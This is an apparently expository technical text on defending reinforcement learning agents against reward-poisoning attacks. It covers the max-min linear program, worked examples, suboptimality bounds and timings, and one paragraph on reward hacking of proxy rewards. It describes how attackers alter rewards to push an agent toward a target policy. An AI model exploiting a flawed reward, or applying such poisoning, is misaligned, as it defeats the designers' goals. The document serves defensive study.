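### Every policy has one of two worst cases

The true score of a policy $\pi$ is its poisoned score plus a correction of $\alpha_{s,a}\,\langle d_{s,a},\psi^\pi\rangle$ for each tied pair, where $d_{s,a}$ is the neighbour's occupancy measure minus the target's and the multiplier $\alpha_{s,a}$ is nonnegative. We call the product $\langle d_{s,a},\psi^\pi\rangle$ the policy's alignment with the tied pair. The defender can compute this alignment for any policy but doesn't know the multipliers.

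The worst-case score then takes one of two values:

$$\min_R\,\langle\psi^\pi,R\rangle=\begin{cases}\langle\psi^\pi,\hat R\rangle & \text{if } \langle d_{s,a},\psi^\pi\rangle\ge 0 \text{ for every tied pair},\\[2pt] -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To prove this, first suppose no alignment is negative. Every correction is then zero or more, so the true score is at least the poisoned score. Setting all the multipliers to zero gives $R=\hat R$, which belongs to the plausible set, so the minimum equals the poisoned score. Now suppose the alignment with some tied pair is negative. If the other multipliers are zero and this pair's multiplier grows, the rewards remain plausible and the score falls without limit.

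No policy falls between these two outcomes. A policy with an alignment of −0.001 has no guarantee, because the multiplier has no upper limit, and a multiplier of a million would put the policy's true score 1,000 below its poisoned score. If a policy's alignment is zero or positive, its true score is at least as high as its poisoned score, so the worst case is that nobody changed the rewards.

The condition is easier to interpret with $d_{s,a}$ written out:

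$$\langle\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}},\psi^\pi\rangle\ \ge\ \langle\psi^{\pi_\dagger},\psi^\pi\rangle .$$

Each side of the condition measures how much two policies overlap in how they spend their time. The defender's policy has to overlap with the neighbour at least as much as with the target. The attack raised the rewards of pairs on which the target spends more time than the neighbour, and lowered those of pairs on which the neighbour spends more. If a policy satisfies the condition, the time it spends on pairs that may be better than they look offsets its losses on pairs that may be worse than they look.

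### The linear program

A policy with a worst-case score of minus infinity can't be the answer if any other policy has a finite one. So the defender discards every policy with a negative alignment and takes the one with the highest poisoned score among the rest. Written in terms of occupancy measures, the problem is

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\psi\ge 0}\quad &\langle\psi,\hat R\rangle\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\langle d_{s,a},\psi\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{for every tied pair }(s,a),\\ &\psi\ \text{satisfies the Bellman flow constraints.}\end{aligned}$$

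The last line ensures that some policy has the occupancy measure $\psi$. The vectors $d_{s,a}$ depend only on the target policy and the transition probabilities, so the defender can compute them beforehand, and the alignment constraints are linear inequalities in $\psi$, one for each tied pair. Without these constraints, the problem is ordinary planning on the poisoned rewards, and its solution is the target policy.

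Banihashem and colleagues show in their preprint that at least one policy always satisfies these inequalities. Because there are at least two actions, some policies never take the target's action in any state. Such a policy shares no state-action pair with the target, so its overlap with the target is zero. Its overlap with a neighbour is a sum of products of non-negative shares, so it can't be negative, and all the alignment constraints hold. The allowed occupancy measures also form a closed and bounded set, so one of them achieves the highest poisoned score.

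From the poisoned rewards to the defence policy, the full procedure is:

1. Find the best policy under $\hat R$ with any standard planning method. This is the target policy $\pi_\dagger$.
2. Compute the occupancy measures of the target and of each of its neighbours.
3. Compute how far each neighbour trails the target under $\hat R$. The pairs whose neighbours trail by exactly $\epsilon$, up to a small numerical tolerance, are the tied pairs.
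4. For each tied pair, subtract the target's occupancy measure from the neighbour's to get $d_{s,a}$.
5. Solve the linear program. Call the solution $\psi_{\max}$.
6. Read off the defence policy $\pi_{\mathcal D}$ by dividing each entry of $\psi_{\max}$ by the total for its state.

The solver also returns the guaranteed minimum $\langle\psi_{\max},\hat R\rangle$ as the optimal value of the program. If step 3 finds no tied pairs, the plausible set contains only $\hat R$ and the procedure returns the target policy. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, treat such a defence as a function that maps poisoned rewards and a parameter to a policy.

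### The two-state environment, solved by hand

After the least-cost attack on the two-state environment, the agent sees a reward of 2 for staying in state 1, 0 for switching out of it, and 1 for either action in state 2. The only tied neighbour is the policy that always stays. Multiplied by 4, its alignment constraint is

$$2\,\psi(2,\text{stay})\ \ge\ \psi(1,\text{stay})+\psi(2,\text{switch}).$$

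The best solution never switches out of state 1, where switching earns nothing. The only remaining unknown is $w$, the share of time that the agent spends switching out of state 2. By the flow constraints, the agent spends $0.5+w$ staying in state 1 and $0.5-2w$ staying in state 2, and its poisoned score is $1.5+w$. The defender therefore chooses the largest $w$ that satisfies the alignment constraint, which becomes $1-4w\ge 0.5+2w$ and gives $w=1/12$. The resulting defence policy always stays in state 1 and switches out of state 2 with probability 0.2. Its poisoned score is 19/12, or about 1.58.

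The table compares this policy with three others under several members of the plausible set. The single multiplier $\alpha$ determines the true rewards, and its actual value is 4.

| Policy | True score | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=2/3$ | $\alpha=4$ | $\alpha=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (head for 1) | $1.75-0.25\alpha$ | 1.75 | 1.58 | 0.75 | −3.25 |
| Defence | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
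| Always stay | $1.5+0.125\alpha$ | 1.5 | 1.58 | 2 | 4 |
| Head for 2 | $0.75+0.375\alpha$ | 0.75 | 1 | 2.25 | 8.25 |

The defence more than doubles the agent's actual score, from 0.75 to 1.58. Its score is the same in every column because the alignment constraint holds with equality, so the score doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The policy that never takes the target's actions heads for state 2. It satisfies the constraint, as expected from the feasibility argument, but guarantees only 0.75.

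The row for always staying shows a guaranteed score of 1.5 and a score of 2 under the true rewards. The defence's guaranteed score is 0.08 higher, but its true score is 0.42 lower. The max-min criterion still ranks the defence higher because it uses only each policy's lowest score, which for both policies occurs at $\alpha=0$, where there was no attack. A defender who was confident that someone had changed the rewards substantially would prefer to stay. Banihashem and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian version, with prior beliefs about the attacker or the true rewards, could do better by ruling out implausible candidates.

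### The guarantee and why it can't be improved

The main theorem states that the defence policy does at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones:

$$\langle\psi^{\pi_{\mathcal D}},R\rangle\ \ge\ \langle\psi^{\pi_{\mathcal D}},\hat R\rangle .$$

Banihashem and colleagues call the right-hand side a certificate. The defender can't compute the true score, but it can compute this lower bound before the agent acts. The score the naive agent expects is not guaranteed. In the two-state environment, the naive agent expects 1.75 and earns 0.75, whereas the defended agent is guaranteed at least 1.58.

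No policy has a higher guaranteed minimum. A policy with a negative alignment has no minimum, and any other policy's minimum is its poisoned score, which the linear program makes as large as possible. At $\alpha=2/3$ in the table, the target, the defence and the policy of always staying all score 1.58, and no policy scores more. Those rewards are plausible, so this also shows directly that no policy can guarantee more than 1.58. By the duality theorem of linear programming, such a reward function always exists. The solver finds it too, because the multipliers it attaches to the alignment constraints are the required values of $\alpha_{s,a}$.

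The guaranteed score depends on the poisoned rewards. It may be low, and the theorem doesn't bound how far it lies below the best achievable true score. The guarantee also relies on the assumption about the attacker. For example, the clumsy attacker raised the reward for staying in state 1 from 1 to 7 and changed nothing else. The same neighbour is tied, and the linear program returns the same defence policy as before, but with a certificate of 5.08. The policy's true score is still 1.58, which beats the target's 0.75 but is far below the certificate. The certificate is wrong because the true rewards lie outside the set that the defender considered.

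### When actions do not affect the next state

The solution has a simple form if the agent's actions don't influence where it goes next. A website that picks an article for each visitor is roughly in this position if its picks have no effect on who arrives next. Every policy then spends the same share of time $\mu(s)$ in state $s$. The target and its neighbour $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ differ only in what they do there, so $d_{s,a}$ is $\mu(s)$ for the pair $(s,a)$, $-\mu(s)$ for the target's own action in $s$, and zero everywhere else. The alignment constraint reduces to

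$$\pi(a|s)\ \ge\ \pi(\pi_\dagger(s)\,|\,s).$$

In other words, the agent must take each tied action at least as often as the target's action. The flow constraints now only require the shares in each state to add up to $\mu(s)$, so the linear program splits into a separate small problem for each state.

In each state $s$, the solution is to choose uniformly among the target's action and the $k_s$ tied actions. Each of these has probability $1/(k_s+1)$, and all other actions have probability zero.

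The proof shows that shifting probability between actions can raise the poisoned score of any policy that satisfies the constraints, except the equal mixture of the target's action and the tied actions. Under the poisoned rewards, the target's action is the best in the state, the tied actions trail it by exactly $\epsilon/\mu(s)$, and the remaining actions trail by more. If a policy sometimes takes one of the remaining actions, spreading that probability evenly over the target's action and the tied ones raises the score. This violates no constraint, because all of their probabilities rise by the same amount. If a policy takes some tied action more often than the target's action, spreading the excess evenly over the whole group also raises the score, because part of the excess goes to the target's action.

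The agent takes the tied actions exactly as often as the target's action, so its alignment with every tied pair is zero. Its true score then equals its poisoned score, whatever the true rewards are. The defender knows the exact return in advance but gains nothing if the attack was large.

The mixture also lowers the poisoned score by a predictable amount. In state $s$ the agent takes a tied action with probability $k_s/(k_s+1)$ and loses $\epsilon/\mu(s)$ each time. The agent spends a share $\mu(s)$ of its time in $s$, so that state lowers the score by $\epsilon k_s/(k_s+1)$, which is less than $\epsilon$. Summed over all states, the loss is less than $|S|\epsilon$, so the certificate is less than $|S|\epsilon$ below the target's poisoned score.

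In the one-state example with seven actions, the poisoned rewards were 8 for the target's action $a_4$ and 7 for the tied actions $a_1$ and $a_7$. The defence plays each of the three with probability 1/3 and earns

$$\frac{7+8+7}{3}=\frac{22}{3}\approx 7.33$$

under the poisoned rewards. Under the true rewards it earns $(10+3+9)/3$, which is also 22/3. The two agree because every plausible reward function has the same sum over these three actions, so an agent that plays them equally often always earns 22/3. The best action, $a_1$, has a true reward of 10. The defence falls 2.67 short of that, compared with 7 for an agent that follows the target.

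No deterministic policy can guarantee more than 7. The agent chooses $a_4$ a third of the time to collect some of that action's higher poisoned reward, and it chooses $a_1$ and $a_7$ equally often to protect its return in case the reward of $a_4$ is false.

The example also shows why the defender has to identify all the tied pairs. Suppose a small recording error changes the poisoned reward of $a_7$ to 6.99. A defender who knows the margin is 1 but allows no tolerance for error would find that only $a_1$ is tied. It would mix $a_1$ and $a_4$ equally and compute a guaranteed minimum of 7.5, but the policy's true score is $(10+3)/2$, or 6.5. Treating an extra pair as tied is a safer mistake. The unnecessary constraint may lower the guaranteed minimum, but the agent still achieves that minimum.

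### The four-state chain

When actions do affect the next state, the mixture is usually far from equal. Banihashem and colleagues illustrate this with the four-state chain mentioned at the start, which they took from Rakhsha and colleagues. The chain has states $s_0$ to $s_3$, and the agent starts in $s_0$. Moves fail 10% of the time, taking the agent to one of the other three states at random. The discount factor is 0.99. The true rewards depend only on the state: −2.5 in $s_0$, 0.5 in $s_1$ and $s_2$, and −0.5 in $s_3$. The best policy moves back and forth between $s_1$ and $s_2$.

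The attacker wants the agent always to go right, so that it ends up in $s_3$ and mostly stays there. With a margin of 0.1, the least-cost attack makes four noticeable changes:

| State and action | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, right | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| $s_2$, left | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| $s_2$, right | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| $s_3$, right | −0.50 | 0.19 |

The only tied pair is going left in $s_2$. The defence policy agrees with the target in the other three states, but in $s_2$ it goes left with probability 0.94 and right with probability 0.06. (Banihashem and colleagues gave the defender only an upper limit of 0.2 on the margin, which leads to the same policy here.)

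Even a 6% chance of going right in $s_2$ has a large effect on where the agent spends its time. Going right usually takes the agent to $s_3$, where it keeps trying to go right, as the target policy does, and stays for about ten steps on average. If the agent always went left in $s_2$, it would spend 23% of its discounted time in $s_3$. With the 6% chance of going right it spends 34% there, and under the target policy it would spend 79%.

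The next table gives the scores of these policies and the best policy. The scores for always going left in $s_2$ are calculated from the same rewards and transition probabilities, and Banihashem and colleagues report the other poisoned and true scores.

| Policy | Poisoned score | Worst-case score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.11 | $-\infty$ | −0.42 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
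| Target, but always left in $s_2$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Best under the true rewards | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.34 |

(The caption of the published figure has the target's two scores the wrong way round. Recomputing them from the rewards confirms the order given here.)

The defence raises the true score from −0.42 to 0.03, a little more than half of the way to the best achievable score of 0.34. As in the two-state environment, a simpler policy would have done better. An agent that always goes left in $s_2$ has a guaranteed minimum only 0.02 below that of the defence, and its true score is 0.11 higher. The best policy also has a finite worst-case score, but the defender cannot recognise it as the best because it looks worse than the other three under the poisoned rewards.

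### Computing time

The defender has to compute the occupancy measures of the target policy and its neighbours, at most $|S|\cdot|A|$ policies in total. Each requires solving a system of $|S|$ linear equations, which takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations, so this step takes on the order of $|S|^4|A|$ operations. The linear program has $|S|\cdot|A|$ variables and a similar number of constraints. Banihashem and colleagues put its worst-case running time at $O(|S|^4|A|^4)$, which also bounds the running time of the whole procedure.

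They timed the attack and the defence on longer versions of the chain, with extra states between $s_2$ and $s_3$. The times are averages over ten runs on a laptop with 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Number of states | Attack (seconds) | Defence (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1.83 |

The two optimisation problems are similar in size, but the defence takes longer, partly because the defender must first find the target policy, the smallest lead and the tied pairs to set up the linear program. Going from 10 to 100 states made the defence about 20 times slower, far less than the factor of 10,000 that the worst-case bound allows. All these chains have only two actions, so the timings don't show how running time grows with the number of actions.

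Banihashem and colleagues expect the defence to be practical wherever an attacker can solve the attack problem. Computing either the attack or the defence requires exact transition probabilities and a table with an entry for every state and action. This rules out most large applications of reinforcement learning, where the agent has neither and uses function approximation, i.e. a model such as a neural network that estimates values for states the agent has never visited.

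## How the defence compares with obeying the attacker

The certificate guarantees the agent a minimum true score, but another policy might have scored far more. The defence could even do worse than the target policy that the attacker wanted the agent to follow. To compare policies, Banihashem and colleagues use the suboptimality gap, which is the best achievable true score minus the true score of the policy in question:

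$$\Delta^\pi=\rho^{\pi^*}-\rho^\pi .$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true rewards, and $\rho$ without a hat is a score under those rewards. The 2021 preprint calls the gap "attack influence" and proves four theorems that compare the defence's gap with the target policy's. The journal version omits these theorems and lists a full treatment of the gap as future work.

In the one-state example, the target's gap is 7 and the defence's is 8/3, or about 2.7. If the true rewards of $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ had been 507, −492 and 7, the attacker would have produced the same poisoned rewards, but the defence would have scored 7.33 against a best possible 507, a gap of about 500. No policy can rule out a large gap, because every policy takes either $a_1$ or $a_7$ at most half the time, and either could be the valuable one. The defender therefore can't put a fixed limit on the gap. But the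 target's gap would have been 999, about twice the defence's, which suggests looking for a limit relative to the target's gap.

### When the defence beats the target

A policy's true score is its poisoned score plus, for each tied pair, the unknown multiplier $\alpha_{s,a}$ times the policy's alignment with that pair. Write $\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi)$ for the alignment $\langle d_{s,a},\psi^\pi\rangle$, and $\hat\Delta=\hat\rho^{\,\pi_\dagger}-\hat\rho^{\,\pi_{\mathcal D}}$ for the amount by which the defence trails the target under the poisoned rewards. The difference between their true scores is then

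$$\rho^{\pi_{\mathcal D}}-\rho^{\pi_\dagger}=-\hat\Delta+\sum_{\text{tied }(s,a)}\alpha_{s,a}\,\big(\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi_{\mathcal D})-\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi_\dagger)\big).$$

The defender knows everything on the right except the multipliers. The preprint's alignment condition requires

$$\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi_{\mathcal D})\ \ge\ \Gamma_{s,a}(\pi_\dagger)\quad\text{for every tied pair.}$$

If this condition holds, no term in the sum is negative, so the defence's return is at most $\hat\Delta$ below the target's, and larger attacks can only favour the defence. In the two-state environment, the alignment is −0.25 for the target and 0 for the defence, and $\hat\Delta$ is 1/6. The defence therefore has the higher return when the multiplier exceeds 2/3, and here the multiplier is 4.

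The linear program keeps the defence's alignments nonnegative, so only a tied pair with which the target has a positive alignment can violate the condition. The defender can check for such pairs before the agent acts, because the alignments depend only on the policies and the transition probabilities.

### A bound on the defence's gap

Under the alignment condition, Theorem 2 of the preprint limits the defence's gap to a fraction $\kappa$ of the target's gap, plus terms that the defender can compute:

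$$\Delta^{\pi_{\mathcal D}}\ \le\ \max\Big\{\hat\Delta,\ \ \kappa\,\big(\Delta^{\pi_\dagger}+\epsilon\big)+\hat\Delta-\epsilon\Big\},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\zeta}{1+\zeta}.$$

The number $\zeta$ comes from the alignments:

$$\zeta=\max_{\text{tied }(s,a),\ \text{deterministic }\pi}\ \frac{\langle d_{s,a},\,\psi^{\pi}-\psi^{\pi_{\mathcal D}}\rangle}{\langle d_{s,a},\,\psi^{\pi_{\mathcal D}}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger}\rangle}.$$

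The numerator is how much better aligned some other policy could be than the defence, and the denominator is how much better aligned the defence is than the target. If the denominator is zero for some tied pair, $\kappa$ is 1. Finding the best-aligned policy for a tied pair is an ordinary planning problem, because $\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi)$ is the score $\pi$ would have if the rewards were $d_{s,a}$.

For the proof, let $C(\pi)$ be a policy's true score minus its poisoned score, i.e. the sum of its alignments weighted by the multipliers. By the definition of $\zeta$, the best policy's alignment with each tied pair exceeds the defence's by at most $\zeta$ times the defence's lead over the target. Multiplying by $\alpha_{s,a}$ and summing gives

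$$C(\pi^*)-C(\pi_{\mathcal D})\ \le\ \zeta\,\big(C(\pi_{\mathcal D})-C(\pi_\dagger)\big).$$

The left side and the bracket on the right add up to $C(\pi^*)-C(\pi_\dagger)$, so the left side is at most a fraction $\kappa$ of this sum. Each suboptimality gap is a difference of this kind plus a difference in poisoned scores. The best policy scores at least $\epsilon$ lower than the target under the poisoned rewards, and substituting this gives the second term of the maximum. The first term covers the case where the target is itself the best policy, in which the defence loses at most $\hat\Delta$ by departing from it.

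The table applies the theorem to the three running examples. The fractions and bounds follow from the rewards and transition probabilities given earlier.

| Environment | Target's gap | Defence's gap | Fraction $\kappa$ | Bound on defence's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, seven actions | 7 | 2.67 | 0.50 | 3.67 |
| Two states | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Four-state chain | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

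In the two-state environment, the bound is loose by 0.3 because the best policy scores 1 less than the target under the poisoned rewards, while the proof uses only the margin of 0.25. The fraction is exact there, because each unit increase in the multiplier adds 0.625 to the target's gap and 0.375 to the defence's, which is 60% as much.

The bound is below the target's gap only if that gap exceeds $\hat\Delta/(1-\kappa)-\epsilon$. This threshold is 0.33 in the one-state example, 0.17 in the two-state environment and 0.04 in the chain, so the bound is informative in all three. The defender can compute the threshold but not the target's gap, so it can't tell whether the attack was large enough for the bound to show an improvement.

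### How the fraction depends on the transitions

Theorem 3 replaces $\kappa$ with an expression that doesn't mention the defence policy. It uses two properties of the environment:

- $\beta$ is the largest change in the share of time spent in any one state when the agent changes the target's action in a single state.
- $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state.

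Let $x=\beta/\mu_{\min}^2$. If $x\le1$, the alignment condition holds and the bound of Theorem 2 applies with

$$\kappa=\frac{1+2x}{2+x}.$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$ | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1 |

If actions don't affect the next state, $\beta$ is zero and the fraction is one half. At $x=1$ the fraction is 1, and the theorem only bounds the defence's gap by $\Delta^{\pi_\dagger}+\hat\Delta$, which already follows from the alignment condition.

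The proof bounds the numerator and denominator of $\zeta$ separately. Let $m$ be the share of time that the target spends in the state $s$ of a tied pair. The neighbour never takes the target's action in $s$, which contributes $-m^2$ to the target's alignment. The other states contribute at most $\beta$ in total, so the target's alignment is at most $\beta-m^2$. The defence's alignment is at least zero, so the denominator is at least $m^2-\beta$. For the numerator, no policy has an alignment above $m^2+2\beta m/\mu_{\min}$. Dividing the two bounds and using $m\ge\mu_{\min}$ gives $\zeta\le(1+2x)/(1-x)$, and the formula for $\kappa$ follows.

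Few environments in which actions matter meet the condition $x\le1$. With 100 states, $\mu_{\min}$ is at most 0.01, so meeting the condition requires that changing one action shift the share of time spent in any state by no more than 0.0001. In the two-state environment, $\beta$ is 0.25, four times the limit. In the four-state chain, $\beta$ is at least 0.56, about 500 times the limit, because going left in $s_2$ moves most of the agent's time out of $s_3$. Theorem 2 still applies to both environments, so a defender would do better to compute $\zeta$ directly.

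The additive terms can also be large. If actions don't affect the next state, $\hat\Delta$ is at most $|S|\epsilon$, and Banihashem and colleagues use this to remove $\hat\Delta$ from the bound:

$$\Delta^{\pi_{\mathcal D}}\ \le\ \max\Big\{|S|\,\epsilon,\ \ \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\pi_\dagger}+\tfrac{2|S|-1}{2}\,\epsilon\Big\}.$$

For the one-state example, the bound is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, while the actual gap is 2.67. With 100 states and a margin of 0.1, the second term is nearly 10, which is comparable to the reward for a single step. The bound is then below the target's gap only if that gap is above 19.9.

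### Why no defence can do much better than half

Theorem 7 shows that in some environments every defence has a gap nearly half as large as the target's under some plausible rewards. One such environment has a single state with $k+1$ actions, where the poisoned reward is $\epsilon$ for the target's action and 0 for the other $k$. Whatever policy the defender picks, it takes at least one of those $k$ actions with probability at most $1/k$. The true rewards may be some large number $\eta$ for that action, $\epsilon-\eta$ for the target's action and 0 for the rest, since an attacker would have turned these into the same poisoned rewards.

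The best policy scores $\eta$, and the target's gap is $2\eta-\epsilon$. The defender's policy scores at most $\eta/k$, so its gap is at least $(1-1/k)\,\eta$. For large $\eta$, the defender's gap is at least $(1-1/k)/2$ times the target's, and this factor approaches one half as the number of actions grows. Adding a constant to the bound doesn't help, since $\eta$ can be large enough to outweigh it.

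The argument holds only when many actions are tied. With only two, as in the one-state example, the limit is one quarter of the target's gap, and the agent can achieve it by tossing a coin between $a_1$ and $a_7$ and never taking the target's action, $a_4$. If the attack concentrated on $a_1$, the true rewards of $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ are $7+\alpha$, $8-\alpha$ and 7. For a large attack, the coin toss then has a gap of $\alpha/2$, the defence about $\alpha$, and the target about $2\alpha$. The defence's fraction of one half is close to the best possible when many actions are tied, but it is twice as large as necessary here.

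### When the defence is worse than the target

The alignment condition fails if the defence is less well aligned than the target with even one tied pair. By Theorem 4, for any $\delta>0$ some plausible true rewards then make the defence's gap exceed the target's by at least $\delta$. Setting all the other multipliers to zero and increasing this pair's multiplier produces such rewards, because the target's true score then rises relative to the defence's without limit.

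This requires at least two tied pairs. The target must have a negative alignment with one of them, because otherwise it satisfies all the constraints of the linear program and is itself the defence policy. It must also have a positive alignment with another, and the defence gives up some of that alignment to protect against the first pair.

Both can happen in the two-state environment if the agent starts in state 1 with probability 0.9 and the attacker wants it to stay wherever it is. Suppose the margin is 0.09 and the poisoned rewards are those in the table. The target scores 2 under these rewards and its two neighbours each score 1.91, so both neighbours are tied.

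| State and action | Poisoned reward | Possible true reward | Target's share | Defence's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 1, switch | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 2, stay | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 2, switch | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.13 |

The target's alignment is −0.765 with switching out of state 1 and 0.035 with switching out of state 2. The defence's alignment with both is zero, so it scores 1.69 under every plausible reward function. Under the true rewards in the table, the target scores 2.7 and the best policy scores 2.91. The defence therefore falls 1.22 short of the best policy, almost six times the target's shortfall of 0.21.

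More generally, the target's true score minus the defence's is

$$0.31-0.765\,\alpha_1+0.035\,\alpha_2,$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the multipliers for switching out of states 1 and 2. The table has $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=20$. If $\alpha_2$ were 200, the target would score 9 and the defence still 1.69. With $\alpha_1=4$ and $\alpha_2=0$, on the other hand, the target would score −1.06. The defence accepts a possible loss relative to the target because the target has no guaranteed minimum. A defender can see from the alignments that the condition fails, but the poisoned rewards don't reveal which multiplier is large.

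### Objections to the max-min objective

Even when the defence outperforms the attacker's target policy, its guaranteed score may be low. The defence protects the agent against large attacks but does not exploit the possibility that one took place.

The coin toss in the one-state example shows how much this can lower the actual score. Its guaranteed minimum is 7, compared with 7.33 for the defence, but it scores 9.5 under the true rewards. A defender who chose it would give up 0.33 of the guarantee and gain 2.17 in actual score. However, with max-min the defender doesn't have to judge how likely or how large an attack is. The coin toss is the better choice only if $\alpha_1+\alpha_7$ exceeds 2/3, and the defender cannot tell from the table whether it does.

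Banihashem and colleagues suggest optimising performance relative to the target policy instead, which they describe as a possibly weaker goal because the target may itself perform arbitrarily badly. Taken literally, this goal doesn't work as a defence, because maximising the smallest possible value of $\rho^\pi-\rho^{\pi_\dagger}$ over the plausible set always gives the target policy. The plausible set includes the poisoned rewards themselves, under which every other policy scores less than the target, so only the target avoids a possible loss. A useful version has to allow some loss when there was no attack, as the $\hat\Delta$ in Theorem 2 does. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible suboptimality gap, has a different problem in the one-state example, where every policy's gap is unbounded.

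A relative guarantee is more useful if the baseline is a policy that the defender trusts, such as one in use before anyone could have tampered with the rewards. The only change to the linear program is that the new policy's alignment with each tied pair must be at least the baseline's, instead of at least zero. The new policy then beats the baseline under the true rewards by at least as much as it does under the poisoned ones.

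Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a related problem. In reward hacking, there is no attacker, but the agent exploits flaws in a proxy, an imperfect reward function written by its designers. Liu and colleagues assume that the true rewards have a known correlation $r$ with the proxy on the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. They then maximise the worst-case score over all reward functions with that correlation. For any policy that takes only actions the reference policy sometimes takes in the same states, the improvement over the reference policy is at least

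$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

Here $g$ is the policy's gain in proxy score over the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far its occupancy measure departs from the reference policy's. Proxy and true rewards are each measured in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy. With $r=0.8$ and a proxy gain of 0.5, a policy with $\chi^2=0.29$ has a guaranteed improvement of 0.28. If the same gain requires $\chi^2=1.25$, the lower bound falls to −0.2, so the policy may be worse than the reference. This result doesn't carry over directly to poisoning, because an attacker has no reason to preserve the correlation.

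As the other alternative, Banihashem and colleagues suggest a Bayesian defence that would use prior beliefs about the true rewards. To maximise its expected score, an agent needs only the average of each true reward under its updated beliefs. In the one-state example, suppose it expects both multipliers to average $m$. It then expects $7+m$ from $a_1$ or $a_7$ and $8-2m$ from $a_4$, so it avoids $a_4$, the target's action, whenever $m$ is above 1/3. Under the actual rewards it would then earn 10 or 9, more than the defence's 7.33. However, this approach depends on accurate beliefs, and an agent that wrongly expected no attack would pick $a_4$ and earn 3.

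The closest later work is probably *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025), which shares an author with the original defence. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the best action from a history of actions and rewards, using many tasks from the same distribution. During part of the training, a separate attacker for each task corrupts some of the rewards, so the transformer learns which true rewards are likely behind a corrupted history. The task distribution therefore acts as the prior. In bandit problems, which have no changing state, the trained model outperformed standard algorithms designed to withstand corrupted rewards.

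Sasnauskas and colleagues, however, study a different attacker, who tries to lower the agent's return under a soft limit on the changes and has no particular target policy. Training their defence also requires clean versions of the tasks and the correct best actions. Their method offers better typical performance but no proven minimum return. Nika and colleagues prove guarantees against adaptive attackers, but they compare the defender with the best fixed setting of the defence's own parameter. Their guarantees therefore don't establish how the defender compares with the target policy.

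## Defending without knowing the attacker's margin

So far the defender has known the attack margin $\epsilon$. Few attackers would disclose this number, but a defender may have some idea of how large it could be. Banihashem and colleagues therefore give the defender an upper bound on it, the assumed margin $\epsilon_{\mathcal D}$. The max-min problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R,\,\epsilon'}\ \langle\psi^{\pi},R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R=\mathcal A(R,\pi_\dagger,\epsilon'),\quad 0<\epsilon'\le\epsilon_{\mathcal D}.$$

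The hypothetical opponent now picks a margin $\epsilon'$ as well as the true rewards. It may pick any margin up to the assumed one, as long as a least-cost attack with that margin would have produced the poisoned rewards.

### The same linear program solves it

Every candidate margin has its own plausible set, so the defender seems to face infinitely many versions of the old problem. Nearly all of them are trivial. Let $\hat\epsilon$ again be the target's smallest lead over a neighbour under the poisoned rewards. Then the plausible set for a candidate margin $\epsilon'$ depends on how it compares with $\hat\epsilon$:

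- If $\epsilon'>\hat\epsilon$, the set is empty. At least one neighbour is closer to the target than such an attacker would have allowed.
- If $\epsilon'<\hat\epsilon$, the set contains only $\hat R$. No neighbour trails by exactly $\epsilon'$, so an attacker with that margin would have changed nothing.
- If $\epsilon'=\hat\epsilon$, the set is the same cone as in the known-margin case.

The opponent can therefore choose any rewards in the cone if the assumed margin is at least $\hat\epsilon$. Otherwise, it can choose only the poisoned rewards.

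Theorem 5.2 of the journal version follows from this. If the assumed margin is at least as large as the attacker's, the defender can run the linear program from the known-margin case with

$$\epsilon=\min\{\epsilon_{\mathcal D},\hat\epsilon\}$$

and the solution is the policy with the highest worst-case score. The certificate also carries over, so the policy's true score is at least its poisoned score.

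After a real attack, $\hat\epsilon$ equals the attacker's margin, so assuming any margin at or above the attacker's gives the same tied pairs, linear program and policy as knowing it exactly. In the one-state example, where the margin was 1, a defender who assumed at most 50 would still play $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ with probability 1/3 each. Banihashem and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a vaguer assumption to weaken the guarantee.

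The assumed margin affects the result only through how it compares with the smallest lead, so the defender is in effect deciding whether to treat that lead as possibly created by an attacker. The table shows the result in the one-state example, where the agent sees rewards of 7, 8 and 7 for $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$.

| Assumed margin | Policy | Certificate | Score if the true rewards are 10, 3, 9 | Score if the true rewards are 7, 8, 7 |
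|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always $a_4$ | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 or more | Equal mixture | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 |

### An assumed margin that is too small

If the defender assumes a margin smaller than the attacker's, every neighbour trails the target by more than the assumed margin. There are then no tied pairs, so the linear program returns the target policy (Theorem 5.3 of the journal version).

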